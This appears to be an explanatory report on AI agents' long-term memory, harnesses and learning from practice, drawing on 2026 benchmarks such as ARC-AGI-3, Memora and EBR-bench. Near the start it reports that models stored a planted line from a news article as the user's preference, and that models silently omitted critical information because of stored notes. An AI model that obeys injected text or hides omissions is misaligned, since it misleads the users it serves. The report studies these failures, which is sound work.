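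**Writing.** During or after each session, the model decides what to record. In January, it might write "booked window seat to Lyon", which records an event but not a preference. It might also record something Marta never said. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) had models summarise a local news article containing one visible line addressed to AI assistants. Gemini and DeepSeek V4 Pro saved that line as the user's preference every time.

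The harness stores the note in a file or database. Many systems also store an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the note's meaning, so that a search can find notes on similar subjects. If the system drops the notes' dates and holds both "prefers window seats" and "prefers aisle seats", later steps can't determine which is newer.

In September, the harness **retrieves** notes by searching for those that resemble the new request and adding the closest ones to the prompt. January's note mentions a train to Lyon, while April's is mostly about phone calls, so the search may return only January's. The assistant would then book a window seat.

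**Updating.** April's preference should replace January's, but a system that only adds notes will keep both. *Your AI Agent Remembers Everything. That's the Problem* (Bronsdon, 2026) cites a test in which the facts changed after the agent had recorded them. An agent that only added notes scored 0.21, while one with no memory scored 0.31. An agent that let the latest entry override earlier ones also scored 0.21. In Marta's case, that rule would let June's temporary request erase April's lasting one, leaving the assistant nothing to go back to in August.

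A model can get updated information wrong even when the whole conversation is in its context window. One part of *When Context Changes* (2026) used dialogues in which a user's preferences change. Of 600 answers, 396 gave the current preference and 82 gave an old one.

**Discarding.** June's note should expire at the end of July, or the assistant will still book extra legroom in September. A survey of 435 papers, also cited by Bronsdon, found that researchers had paid more attention to collecting and retrieving information than to discarding it.

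Compaction combines several of these steps, since whatever writes the shorter history also decides what to discard. If June's session rebooks several trips, the summary might keep "needs extra legroom" and lose "until the end of July". Retrieval takes more work than compaction, but it is safer if the harness keeps the original records, because the agent can retry a failed search with different words. It can't recover a date that is no longer stored anywhere. Rules that apply to the whole task are especially at risk, since they may not come up again for hundreds of steps. Wang and colleagues, who built the HORIZON benchmark, found that planning and memory failures made up a growing share of all failures as tasks got longer.

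A correct note can also do harm. In *Remembered as Brief*, models sometimes left out critical information because they had stored a user's preference for short answers. With irrelevant notes in memory, 4 to 16 percent of answers missed a critical item. When a stored preference for brevity led to an omission, the model did not mention the omission 78 to 96 percent of the time. For three models, even a note describing the user as anxious and bad with numbers raised the rate of missing items by 7 to 12 percentage points, though the user had never asked for less information.

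### Tests across sessions

Older benchmarks of long-term memory mostly test recall of one fact from one earlier conversation. Uddin and colleagues found that 94 percent of the questions in LoCoMo, a widely used test, need evidence from no more than two sessions. Their own benchmark, Memora, simulates ten people who talk to an assistant over a week, a month or a quarter. The quarterly version averages 1,991 sessions per person and 1,171 changes to what the assistant should remember, 37 percent of them updates or deletions.

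Memora also penalises the use of outdated information. Each question has a list of items that the answer should contain and, where something has changed, a list of items that it shouldn't. The score is

FAMA = max(0, MPA − λ(1 − FAA))

where MPA is the share of required items that appear, FAA is the share of outdated items that the answer avoids, and λ is the outdated items' share of all the items on both lists. If Marta's assistant offered "a window or aisle seat", MPA would be 1, FAA would be 0 and λ would be 1/2, for a score of 0.5.

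The table gives scores out of 100 for three of the six memory systems and for one language model, which received as much of the history as would fit in its context window. Remembering means recalling facts, recommending means making a suggestion that fits current preferences, and reasoning means combining facts, for example to work out how much of a budget is left.

| System | Remembering: week / quarter | Recommending: week / quarter | Reasoning: week / quarter |
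|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning tokens | 25.7 / 22.2 | 53.4 / 53.4 | 4.7 / 2.0 |
| A-Mem | 71.8 / 40.8 | 35.0 / 35.0 | 2.0 / 5.0 |
| LangMem | 71.2 / 39.1 | 48.9 / 33.9 | 30.0 / 11.0 |
| MemoBase | 43.6 / 15.2 | 68.9 / 45.6 | 18.0 / 1.0 |

External memory helped most with remembering, but the systems got worse as the history grew. They also lost more points for outdated information over a quarter than over a week. Of the 25 bad recommendations that Uddin and colleagues examined, 16 came from preferences the system should have dropped. In one case, a user had moved from non-fiction to contemporary fiction, but the assistant suggested a historical biography. The researchers also examined 25 reasoning errors, all of which involved missing facts. The low reasoning scores are weaker evidence about current agents because every memory system wrote its answers with GPT-4o-mini, a small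 model from 2024.

*MemoryArena* (He, Wang et al., 2026) tests whether an agent can use what it remembers. Each of its 701 tasks consists of several sessions that depend on one another. For example, an agent buys a television and must later choose a stand that fits it. GPT-5-mini, with the full history in its prompt, got 58 percent of these purchases right but completed only 1 percent of the six-item sets. If all six purchases had been equally hard and the errors independent, it would have completed about 4 percent (0.58⁶). The lower figure suggests that some purchases in a set were much harder than others, which fits the paper's finding that success rates fell in later sessions.

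Adding external memory to the same model didn't reliably help. Across all the tasks, its average success rate was 16 percent with the full history and between 12 and 20 percent with the nine memory and retrieval systems. The clearest gain was in web research, where a simple keyword search over past sessions raised success from 6 to 28 percent. The record of a web research task could exceed 120,000 tokens. When a task needed the exact details of earlier work, searching the original records worked better than condensing them.

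No system completed a single group trip in *MemoryArena*, but that result doesn't show whether the systems forgot preferences or failed to fit many preferences together. Each traveller's plan has 30 slots, and a trip fails if any traveller's plan is wrong. The best model satisfied 62 percent of the individual constraints.

*LongMemEval-V2* (Wu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) has the largest histories, with records of up to 500 earlier tasks, or about 115 million tokens. Its 451 questions cover what an experienced colleague would know after long use of particular websites, such as where a setting is or which steps a procedure needs. The answers are in the records, and without them the best model tested answered 14.1 percent of the questions.

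The best system stored the records as plain files and had a coding agent search them, with instructions and a few helper programs. It reached 72.5 percent accuracy, compared with 69.3 percent for the same agent without those additions and 48.5 percent for the best standard retrieval method. Increasing the records from 25 million tokens to 115 million lowered the best system's accuracy only from 74.9 to 70.1 percent. The small model that wrote the final answers reached 82.5 percent on a slightly different set of questions when the researchers gave it the right excerpts and some notes, so failed searches account for perhaps ten points of the best system's errors. Each of that system's searches took about two minutes, which is slow for an agent that needs to check its memory often. The researchers' faster method took 26 seconds.

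So agents have become fairly good at finding an old fact in a very large record. They are worse at detecting when that fact is out of date, and they may not act on it even when they have it. These tests mostly used small models or models from 2025, so the strongest agents of late 2026 would probably score higher.

### Whether notes count as memory

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, October 2025) proposes measuring artificial general intelligence against the abilities of a well-educated adult. It divides these abilities into ten areas, each worth 10 percent of the score. GPT-4 scored 27 percent and GPT-5 scored 57 percent, but both got zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning new information from recent experience. The paper's examples of this ability are simple, such as recalling an address that the user mentioned earlier in the day.

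OpenAI had announced six months earlier that ChatGPT would remember more of a user's past chats, so the zero probably reflects a view of what should count as memory as well as how the model performed. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that long context windows and retrieval hide the lack of real long-term memory. They say long contexts take a lot of computation and won't scale to weeks of experience, and that looking up facts in a database can't replace memory that becomes part of how a system thinks. They suggest a module that keeps adjusting the model's weights. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, criticises their equal weighting of the ten areas but agrees about the workarounds, which he says "fake persistence".

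External memory should count when we want to know what an agent can do. A lawyer can handle a case that lasts for years by keeping good files, and we treat that as part of the lawyer's ability. The agent should then have to write and find its own notes, so that its score reflects the kinds of errors in Marta's story. By that standard, the zero is out of date, since agents can now answer many questions about events far outside their context windows.

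Notes are weaker evidence that the model itself has learned anything. They can record that Marta wants an aisle seat, but much of what an experienced travel agent knows is harder to write down. *LongMemEval-V2* gives some support for this distinction. Its best system did worst on questions about recurring pitfalls, answering fewer than half correctly. Even when a coding agent received exactly the right records, it answered only 52 percent of those questions correctly. Later sections cover whether agents improve with practice and whether lasting improvement requires new weights.

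## Unfamiliar environments and the effect of the harness

A planning program in Blocksworld receives the rules before it starts, but a player given an unfamiliar video game without a manual knows only which buttons there are. The player has to find out what the buttons do, remember it, and guess what would count as winning, so such games test planning and memory together. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7 or 99.9 percent on the same set of these games, depending mainly on how much of its own history the harness let it keep.

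### Finding the rules and the goal

A classical planning problem includes a function γ, which gives the result of each action, and a set G of goal states. In an unfamiliar environment the agent receives neither, so it has to explore, build a model of how the environment works, and infer the goal before it can plan. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the technical paper for a benchmark of games set in such environments, treats these abilities as separate parts of intelligence.

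One of the games, FT09, shows how they work together. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) describes a board of colored tiles, some of which carry small patterns. Clicking a tile changes its color, and after a few more clicks the player can see that the colors repeat in a cycle and predict what the next click will do. The player isn't told the goal, and has to guess that each patterned tile shows which of its neighbors should match a certain color and which should not. After that, choosing the clicks is easy, at least until later levels add controls that change several tiles at once.

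An early mistake undermines every later step, since an agent with the wrong goal can plan perfectly and still make no progress. Exploring also has a drawback when the number of actions matters, because an action used to learn what a button does may bring the player no closer to winning.

### LeCun's argument about world models

LeCun's other argument against language models as planners is harder to dismiss than the one about compounding errors. *World Models* (LeCun, 2026), the slides for an April lecture at Brown University, contrasts two kinds of agent. The first kind, in which LeCun includes agents based on language models, goes straight from the current state to an action and has no way to predict what the action would do. The second has a world model, which takes the current state and a possible action and predicts the outcome. The agent can use this model to try out sequences of actions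 and search for one that achieves its aim.

The world model doesn't need to predict every detail. In LeCun's example, someone in a New York office wants to get to Paris. The top-level plan is to reach the airport and catch a plane, and the person can choose that plan without predicting how long it will take to hail a taxi. Lower levels of the model handle the taxi later.

LeCun thinks language models can't acquire such a model of the real world from text. Text consists of discrete symbols from a limited set, so a program can give each possible next symbol a probability, but a video has far too many possible next frames for that. Programs trained to predict every pixel produce blurry pictures. LeCun proposes training on video and sensor data instead, and making predictions in an abstract representation that leaves out whatever is unpredictable. He estimates that a four-year-old has taken in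 slightly more data through the eyes than a language model gets from all its training text.

LeCun also has a company, AMI Labs, that depends on this. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports that the company had raised over $1 billion to develop world models. In *AI for the Real World*, LeCun told Gamble that language models are "just never going to get there" on everyday common sense "and certainly planning".

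### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a good test of the claim that language models can't predict the results of their actions, because an agent can learn how its games work only by acting and seeing what happens. The ARC Prize Foundation, which François Chollet and Mike Knoop founded, released it in March 2026. Each game shows a 64-by-64 grid of cells in 16 colors. The player has at most five keys, an undo and a click, and nothing changes until the player acts. The games contain no letters, numbers or familiar symbols. Most levels after the first combine things the player learned earlier, so a player who forgets them will struggle. There are 25 public games and 110 private ones, which are harder. Half of the private games form the "semi-private" set that ARC Prize uses to test commercial models.

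The score depends on how many actions the player takes compared with people who were also seeing the game for the first time. If a person needs h actions for a level and the agent needs a, the level scores

S = min(1.15, (h/a)²)

Level 2 counts twice as much as level 1, level 3 three times as much, and so on. A game's score can't exceed the weighted share of levels that the agent completed. In a game of six levels, an agent that finishes the first four as efficiently as a person and then gets stuck scores 10/21, or 48 percent. An agent that finishes all six but takes twice as many actions as a person scores 25 percent. Reasoning and tool use that don't affect the game don't count as actions.

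ARC Prize announced that humans score 100 percent, meaning that people can solve every game, not that most people do. It tested each candidate game on ten members of the public and kept the games that at least two of them finished. The value of h comes from someone near the middle of those who completed the level, so people who gave up don't affect it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the public gameplay logs that the average tester scored 48 percent.

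### Scores from March to September 2026

ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported a score of 0.26 percent for frontier AI. The best model in the technical paper, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 percent. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported similarly low scores for two later models, 0.43 percent for GPT-5.5 and 0.18 percent for Claude Opus 4.7. By the end of July, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8 percent and Claude Opus 5 30.2 percent, according to The Decoder.

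OpenAI was puzzled by Sol's result because the same model had settled an open problem in graph theory and finished a Pokémon game. Its engineers found two things in the official harness that made it hard for Sol to learn. The harness discarded the model's reasoning tokens after every action, leaving only its past moves and some brief notes. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters, which is room for about 40 boards at 4,096 characters each.

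OpenAI built a harness that kept the model's reasoning and used compaction instead of dropping old messages. With this harness, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and Sol wrote about a sixth as many output tokens. The Decoder reported this as OpenAI's claim to have beaten Opus 5. But Opus 5's score of 30.2 percent seems to come from the semi-private games. Sol had done much worse on those than on the public games, so the comparison probably favors Sol.

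ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports Astra's results on the semi-private games under two harnesses. In the Standard harness, the model could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. The Provider Adapter harness preserved the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacted long histories. ARC Prize ran both at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it answers.

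| Reasoning effort | Standard: score | Provider Adapter: score | Standard: cost (rounded) | Provider Adapter: cost (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

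Effort made a large difference in the Standard harness and almost none in the other. This makes sense if a model that loses its reasoning after each move has to work out the game again every time, and needs more effort per move to do that properly, while a model that keeps its reasoning has to work it out only once. Maximum effort was also the cheapest setting in both harnesses, presumably because Astra wasted fewer moves.

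Later results moved in the same direction. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent with a provider adapter, and that the team Tufa Labs won the year's ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56 percent. The competition's winning entries are open source and run offline.

### Fewer moves than people

In the Provider Adapter harness at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and 51.7 percent fewer per level on average. Before the launch, ARC Prize's staff had expected that even an AI that could finish the games would need much more trial and error than a person. That is still true of programs that try everything, but the best language models tend either to miss how a game works or to understand it and play about as efficiently as people.

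People are still far cheaper. At high effort, the Provider Adapter run cost about $340 for each of the 55 games. ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 per game attempted, plus $5 per game completed.

Astra's notes during play suggest how it managed with so few moves. It invented a shorthand for each game. In a game called s5i5, where the player changes the length of colored mechanisms, one plan reads "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", with 8 and 10 standing for colors. Another note lists which spot on the grid to click for each operation. In another game, Astra wrote "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", which records the turn, the player's position, that the player is carrying nothing, and the direction it faces. A note like this replaces a board of 4,096 cells with the few facts that matter for the next move. ARC Prize had seen other models write similar notes, but found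 Astra's unusually precise and dense.

### One model in two harnesses

The two columns of Astra's results compare the same model on the same games at the same effort under two harnesses, which is close to a controlled experiment. The headline figures of 62.7 and 99.9 percent aren't quite comparable because they come from different effort settings. At equal effort, the gap ranges from 36 points at maximum effort to about 80 at low effort. The Provider Adapter scores all lie within 3.2 points of one another, in no clear order, so chance can hardly explain the much larger gaps between the harnesses.

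The Provider Adapter harness both preserves reasoning and compacts the history, so the experiment doesn't show which change was responsible for the result. To separate their effects, ARC Prize would need two more runs, one with each feature alone. OpenAI says that each setting helped Sol, but gives a score only for the two together.

In the "none" row at the bottom of the table, Astra's score still rose from 35.2 to 96.7 percent. If "none" means that Astra wrote no hidden reasoning, there was little or none to preserve, so the gain must have come mostly from keeping more of the visible history. Astra also did better in the Standard harness with no reasoning than with a little, possibly because it did its thinking in its visible replies. At launch, ARC Prize's harness carried the model's whole reply over to the next turn, so that thinking would have been kept. ARC Prize doesn't discuss either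 explanation, and the "none" setting may work differently.

Unfamiliarity could also account for some of the gap. OpenAI trains its models with reasoning retained and long conversations summarised. A harness that removes both deprives the model of information and also puts it in a situation it has had little practice with. A model trained from the start to rely on its own notes might lose less performance.

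### Solvers written during play

PRO-LONG, a harness from Duke University (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026), helps to separate the value of a record from the value of preserved reasoning. It adds a log file to an ordinary coding agent, which can already write programs and save its own notes. The harness records every action and every resulting board in the log. The agent decides what to look up and usually searches the log by writing code. Logs could exceed 320,000 lines, too many to read through.

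GPT-5.5 scored 24.0 percent on the public games without the log and 41.2 percent with it. Fox and colleagues then removed parts of the setup to see what mattered:

- With the log but only the ability to read files, the agent scored 23.1 percent. Text search raised this to 27.2, and running Python raised it to 38.3.
- Deleting the agent's own notes and programs after every call cost four points without the log and almost nothing with it.
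- Cutting the context available before compaction from 244,000 tokens to 64,000 did no harm with the log, but lowered the score without it.

So a complete record helped this agent a good deal, provided it could search the record with code. Once it had such a record, a large context window and careful notes mattered much less. The log also helped over repeated attempts at NetHack, a dungeon game in which death is permanent. GPT-5.6's best score in five consecutive games averaged 24.5 percent with a log that carried over between games and 13.5 percent without one.

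The log helped most where the current board doesn't show how the game works. In m0r0, the player moves two blocks through a maze at the same time. With the log, the agent wrote a simulation of the game, extended it as new levels added switches, and used it to search for routes of more than 50 actions. It got a perfect score on all five runs, while the agent without the log averaged 34.2 percent.

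ARC Prize also ran Astra in PRO-LONG. For tu93, a maze with guards, Astra first wrote a program to find its way around, then added one for combat and another for patrolling guards. A further program checked its predictions against what happened. ARC Prize warns against comparing these runs with the human tests, because the people had neither a computer to program nor scratch paper.

### What is left of LeCun's argument

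Astra's success supports LeCun's view that a good planner predicts what its actions will do. The agents that did best on ARC-AGI-3 were often those that wrote down the rules and planned with them. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea in a harness that has a model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against past moves and use it to plan. With Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, the harness scored about 99 percent on the public games without changing the models' weights.

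But the same results are strong evidence against LeCun's description of language-model agents as unable to imagine the effects of their actions. Astra predicted those effects well enough to win games it had never seen in about half as many moves as people took, and in the Provider Adapter harness it did this without writing any code. LeCun also asks in his slides why AI systems can't solve a problem the first time they see it by searching for a solution. By September, Astra was doing roughly that on almost every semi-private game.

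Astra's notes and programs fit LeCun's own definition of a world model quite well, because they predict what an action will lead to, in an abstract form that leaves out irrelevant detail. A defender of LeCun could object that shorthand notes about one game aren't a world model, since the weights haven't changed and the notes are useless in the next game. Those are real limitations, but LeCun's definition doesn't exclude notes that have them.

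Astra's results don't affect LeCun's argument about physical data. ARC-AGI-3 presents the world as a grid of discrete symbols with no noise, which is the kind of data that LeCun had said in April, before those results, suits language models. He repeated the point in Seoul in October, as IT之家's *AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026) reports. LeCun said that language models do well at programming and mathematics because those involve predictable sequences, while most information in the real world is much harder to predict. A grid game can't show whether a language model could work out the rules of a messy kitchen as Astra worked out those of tu93. But the broader claim that language models will never plan no longer looks tenable.

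### Models that build their own harness

Since the harness matters so much, an obvious next step is to let a model write and improve its own, which Lehmann and Vahdati tested in October 2026. They had each of nine combinations of model and reasoning effort build a harness from a minimal starting point, three separate times. Each harness played five development games, and the model then revised its code after seeing the scores and full records. The model went through this cycle twice. The researchers ran all three versions of each of the 27 harnesses on the five development games and on 20 others not used for the revisions, for a total of 2,025 evaluations.

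Two rounds of revising the harnesses raised the average score by 8.42 points on the development games but by only 2.80 on unseen games (95 percent confidence interval −1.44 to 7.35). On the unseen games, nine of the 27 harnesses improved by more than five points, three got worse by more than five, and the other 15 changed by five or less. The study could reliably detect only an average change of about 6.5 points or more, so it doesn't rule out a modest benefit on unseen games, but it does show that gains on the development games overstated gains on unseen ones.

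Some of the trouble came from the models' poor judgment about when to keep the old version. They were allowed to keep it, but each of the 54 revisions changed at least 84 lines of code. Choosing whichever version had scored best on the development games would have raised the average gain to 4.53 points, although Lehmann and Vahdati thought of this rule only after seeing the results. In one case, Sol replaced a chain of connected calls with separate calls and a small memory. This cut the cost per game from $31 to $7, but the score on unseen games fell from 44 to 22 percent.

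Human engineers did better with the same models. Claude Opus 5 averaged about 40 percent on the unseen games with the harnesses it had revised twice, but reached 100 percent on every public game with Tycho, a harness developed by Lehmann, Vahdati and a colleague. The comparison favors Tycho, because its developers used all the public games when choosing among versions. Astra depended less on the harness. It scored between 92.6 and 97.6 percent with the harnesses it built itself, no better than its score on the harder semi-private games with a simple harness that kept its reasoning.

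More engineering doesn't always improve results. ARC Prize (2026) reported in July that Tufa Labs, then leading the competition with a small open model, had found that the model did worse with hand-made tools than when it could improvise its own code.

### The player with a notebook

If Astra needs a particular harness to reach 99.9 percent, it isn't obvious that the ability belongs to Astra. Imagine a woman who forgets everything after each move in FT09 and can win only by keeping notes in a notebook. Most of us would still say she is good at the game if the notebook was blank when she started, because she worked out everything useful in it herself.

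If a friend who knew the game had written "the patterned tiles are instructions" on the first page of the player's notebook, some of the credit would belong to the friend. If the player had a laptop instead and wrote programs on it, we would probably credit her with the programs, but we wouldn't compare her score with that of someone who had only a pencil.

The Provider Adapter harness contains no information about any game, so the rules and plans in those runs came from Astra, and the harness provided continuity. The Standard harness also contains no game information, but it stores less and also tests whether the model can choose what to record. The two scores therefore reflect different abilities. The model clearly matters in either case, since Sol scored 7.8 percent in the official harness in July, while Astra scored 62.7 percent in the Standard harness in September.

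A harness built for one kind of game may not help with another. ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tried the harnesses on the rest. With an early harness from the Duke group, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 97.1 percent on a variant of one game but stayed at 0 on another. ARC Prize took this as evidence that such gains don't carry over to unseen games, and at launch it kept harnesses off its official leaderboard. But the evidence is mixed, because neither game was among the original three, and the harness did carry over to one of them.

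Another way to test whether an ability comes from the model or its harness is to swap harnesses between models. Lehmann and Vahdati tried a few such swaps. Harnesses that Sol had built didn't help two weaker models, Terra and Luna, and even Sol scored close to zero with harnesses that Claude Sonnet had built.

So the answer depends on what we want to know, as it did for external memory. A company that hands work to an agent should care about the combined score of model and harness. Someone who wants to know what training has put into the weights should test every model with the same general-purpose harness, without hints. Taking away all continuity doesn't isolate the model's "real" ability any more than taking away the woman's notebook would isolate hers. ARC Prize now reports results from both of its harnesses, clearly labelled. In its April technical paper, it predicted that the most general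 ideas from outside harnesses would end up inside the companies' own products, where model and harness are even harder to tell apart.

### Closed games

ARC Prize calls Astra's results a major milestone but doesn't claim that Astra has general intelligence. It notes that the benchmark is narrow in scope and format, and that the mechanics and goals of its games are deterministic and closed-ended. Every level has a definite end, the game waits while the player thinks, and most human attempts took less than ten minutes. The same action in the same situation always has the same result, so one click in FT09 is enough to learn what clicking that tile does at that moment. A shop owner who cuts a price and sells more that week learns much less about the effect of the cut, because sales might have gone up anyway.

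## Whether models improve with practice

GPT-6 Astra worked out most of the ARC-AGI-3 games on its first attempt, so its scores there don't show whether it would improve over ten attempts at a harder task. A model can also remember earlier attempts without learning anything useful from them. For example, an agent that sets a shop's prices could have a perfect record of every earlier price cut and still choose the next price no better than it chose the first.

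### Comparing a model with itself

Rising scores are weak evidence of learning, because the later tasks may be easier. High scores are weaker still, since a model may have been good at the task from the start. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, therefore run each system through a series of tasks in two ways. In one run it keeps its experience from earlier tasks, and in the other it starts every task fresh. The gain on task t is the difference between the two scores:

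gain_t = score_t with experience − score_t without experience

Here is how that works with invented scores out of 100.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model, with experience | 70 | 80 | 90 | 80 |
| Strong model, starting fresh | 70 | 80 | 90 | 80 |
| Weak model, with experience | 20 | 45 | 70 | 45 |
| Weak model, starting fresh | 20 | 30 | 40 | 30 |

The strong model's scores rise by 20 points, but they rise just as much when it starts fresh, so its gain from practice is zero. The weak model gains an average of 15 points from practice but never catches up. The strong model is the clear choice for three tasks, but the choice is less obvious for 300.

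To combine tasks with different scoring scales, Asawa and colleagues divide the average gain by the room for improvement:

normalised gain = (average with experience − average without) / (maximum − average without)

The weak model's normalised gain is 15/70, or about 21 percent. This measure can make a small improvement look large when a model starts near the maximum score. A rise from 90 to 95 is a gain of 50 percent, and so is a rise from 20 to 60. Gain can also be negative, if misleading notes lower an agent's score.

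### Ten plays of an obscure board game

The research group Epoch AI tests how well models learn with Earthborne Rangers, a card-based board game about exploring a wilderness. It chose the game because models are unlikely to know it well from training, and because it needs little spatial reasoning. Under the current rules, described in Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, a model plays the first five in-game days of a campaign ten times. Each play offers up to 21 objectives, which the model has to discover. Only the better of the last two plays counts, so the model can use the first eight to experiment. It has a rulebook, a card lookup tool, a map and a folder for notes. Its context window fills up and is compacted several times during each play, so its notes are the only reliable way to keep a specific fact.

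When the benchmark appeared in July 2026, models' scores stayed roughly flat over 10 or 30 plays, according to Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026). GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored higher than models from a year earlier, but only because they started higher.

Much of the trouble came from a mechanic called fatigue, which removes cards from the player's deck. The day ends when the deck runs out, so the cards are the player's health and remaining time as well as resources. An expert takes about 0.6 fatigue per round, which allows about 15 rounds a day. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 took 2.1 and got fewer than eight rounds, while random play takes 3.5 and gets about five. The models often kept chasing objectives before dealing with the creatures and obstacles that were wearing them down.

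The models also experimented very little. Players build a deck before each play, and Epoch AI estimates that the strongest deck can score twice as much as the weakest. There are 32 broad types of deck, but the models spent between half and all of their practice plays on a single type. Even a model that takes good notes has no experience to draw on for decks it never tried.

Generality Labs, which Epoch AI hired to audit the benchmark, found that agents didn't correct contradictions in their notes and filled the notes with irrelevant anecdotes instead of long-term strategies. The auditors wanted Epoch AI to make the agents reorganise their notes regularly, but Epoch AI declined because it considers keeping good notes part of the ability it wants to measure.

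In late July, Epoch AI introduced a measure of gain: the model's score from a ten-play run minus its score from a separate two-play run, in which the model knows it has to do well immediately. Each score is the better of two plays, so luck helps both about equally. At the time of the audit, the gains were negative or indistinguishable from zero. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had gained five objectives in one experimental setting, and other leading models had gained two or three.

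Those gains are substantial on a scale of 21, but the point at which the harness compacted a model's history could matter about as much. GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher, or nearly three objectives, when compaction happened at 250,000 tokens rather than when the context window was almost full. Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 points lower with the earlier compaction.

GPT-6 Astra's results show why improvement must be measured separately from the score. Epoch AI reported in October that Astra had achieved a perfect score on more than half of its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, which let it avoid much of the fatigue and travel that make the game hard. The best human player had used the same trick, but Epoch AI banned the card because it wanted to test more than the discovery of one loophole. Astra could have reached a perfect score whether it discovered the trick through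 practice or saw it as soon as it read the card.

Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* identifies Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 as the first models to improve substantially over ten plays. This overturns the July finding on the same game, within the same year. Better notes are a likely reason, since Epoch AI had observed in October that more capable models took better notes and gained more from practice. But more capable models also plan better, which would help them use their notes.

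The comparison with humans is rough. Epoch AI recruited 15 people through the personal and professional networks of the benchmark's creators, and kept the results of the 13 who didn't drop out early. Participants earned $30 an hour, with bonuses for high scores, and could play for up to 60 hours. People can't be made to forget eight plays, so Epoch AI measured improvement by subtracting each person's best score in the first two plays from their best in the last two. The players knew that their early plays wouldn't count, which may have lowered those scores and inflated the gain, although their transcripts showed earnest effort. Some also already had experience with the game, which would have left them less to learn. These two problems would bias the measured gain in opposite directions, and it is hard to say which is larger.

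### Putting something learnable in the tasks

Asawa and colleagues built six series of tasks to test whether agents learn from practice at work. A single game can't show this, and neither can a series of ordinary benchmark questions if nothing in one question helps with the next. The tasks within each of the six series share a hidden structure that the model can't know from training. The series cover software engineering, database queries, radio monitoring, disease outbreaks, sales forecasts and poker. Two or three experts in each field checked that the work was realistic and that experience should help.

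In the database series, an agent answers 40 questions about Amazon product reviews. The tables have unhelpful names, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for everything else. The agent can make up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and its score is the fraction of those queries it leaves unused. Once it has learned which prices are in cents, it shouldn't need to find out again. Halfway through, the tables get new names and some columns change format, so the agent also has to recognise which of its old knowledge is no longer correct.

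The radio series requires a different kind of learning. Over 90 scans, the agent has to work out which channels belong to transmitters, but many transmitters fall silent for long periods. The agent can report a silent transmitter as dormant only if it has learned from earlier scans, because the current scan alone doesn't reveal it.

Asawa and colleagues tested several forms of memory. The simplest keeps the full history in the context window. With a notepad, the model keeps its own notes. Mem0 extracts memories automatically and retrieves the ten most relevant, while ACE updates a playbook after each task. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, keeps one long conversation and compacts it when necessary. The table gives some of the results, averaged over the six series.

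| Model | Memory | Normalised gain | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Full history | 25.4% ± 3.6 | $30.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code | 23.9% ± 5.7 | $38.60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Notepad | 18.2% ± 3.4 | $31.50 |
| GPT-5.4 | Full history | 20.1% ± 9.1 | $18.40 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mem0 | 20.2% ± 5.9 | $18.30 |
| GPT-5.4 | ACE | 8.6% ± 2.5 | $62.80 |
| GPT-5.4 | Notepad | 7.8% ± 3.0 | $14.30 |
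| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Notepad | 9.4% ± 3.0 | $13.30 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Full history | 6.2% ± 3.8 | $15.20 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Full history | 16.4% ± 3.8 | $7.60 |

Every system in the table learned something. With the same form of memory, the smaller and cheaper Gemini 3 Flash gained more than twice as much as Gemini 3.1 Pro. This is similar to what happened with the weak model in the invented example.

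Asawa and colleagues conclude that simply keeping the history works better than dedicated memory systems, but their results are better evidence against two particular designs than against external memory in general. With GPT-5.4, the full history beat both the notepad and ACE, and ACE was also the most expensive system tested. Mem0 tied with the full history at the same price. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the notepad did slightly better than the full history, though the difference is within the margin of error.

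The memory systems that failed tended to generalise wrongly from a few tasks or to keep information that was no longer true. Models with the full history relied too much on the latest tasks and neglected older ones that had become relevant again.

Asawa and colleagues split each gain into two parts. Stability is the gain on the first task after the environment changes, when the agent has only its earlier knowledge. Plasticity is the gain on the tasks that follow, when it can learn from feedback about the new conditions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad had the highest stability but adapted less well to new information. The full history and Claude Code had the highest plasticity. GPT-5.4 with the full history had almost no stability, so nearly all of its gain came from repeated tasks under the same conditions.

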